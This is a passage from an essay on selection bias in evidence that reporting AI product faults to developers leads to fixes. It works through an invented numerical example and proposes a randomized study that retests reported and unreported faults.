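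All three confirmed improvements involved repeat testing because nobody could have confirmed them without a second test. Developers may have corrected many other reported faults without anyone outside noticing.

These products are also much simpler than a chatbot. A sepsis model produces one number, and Epic could retrain it for that single purpose. Changing how a chatbot answers questions about delusions may also change how it answers a novelist or a worried parent, so the developer would need to test those answers too.

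A bigger difficulty is that these cases are famous. Researchers are more likely to write about a fix than about an unanswered email, and readers are more likely to remember it. This selection can make a tactic look effective when it isn't. In an invented example, 1,000 research teams each find a fault, and 200 of them contact the developer directly while 800 don't. Developers fix 10% of the faults in each group, which is 20 fixes with contact and 80 without, so contact makes no difference.

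Teams that have been in direct contact with developers are more likely to stay interested. Suppose they retest half of their fixed products, while the other teams retest only 5% of theirs. The literature would then contain ten confirmed fixes with direct contact and four without. Anyone who studied those 14 successes would find that 71% involved direct contact, compared with 20% of all reports. They would probably recommend direct contact to everyone.

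Contacting developers may help, and the work on risk scores is good evidence that it sometimes does. But six cases chosen because people had heard of them can't show how often it helps or how often developers ignore a report. The usual result may be closer to the vague company statements in the AI Incident Database, or to the legal publishers' replies to the Stanford tests.

A fairer study would start with the reports instead of the fixes. Researchers could pick 200 published failures at random from a single year and ask each team whether it had contacted the developer. A year later, they would rerun every test, including the obscure ones, along with questions about similar faults that nobody had reported. If reported faults fell from 40% of answers to 10% while unreported ones fell from 40% to 25%, the reports might account for about 15 points of the improvement. The researchers would have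 to run both sets of questions and save the answers at the start, because the old versions may be gone when it is time to compare them.
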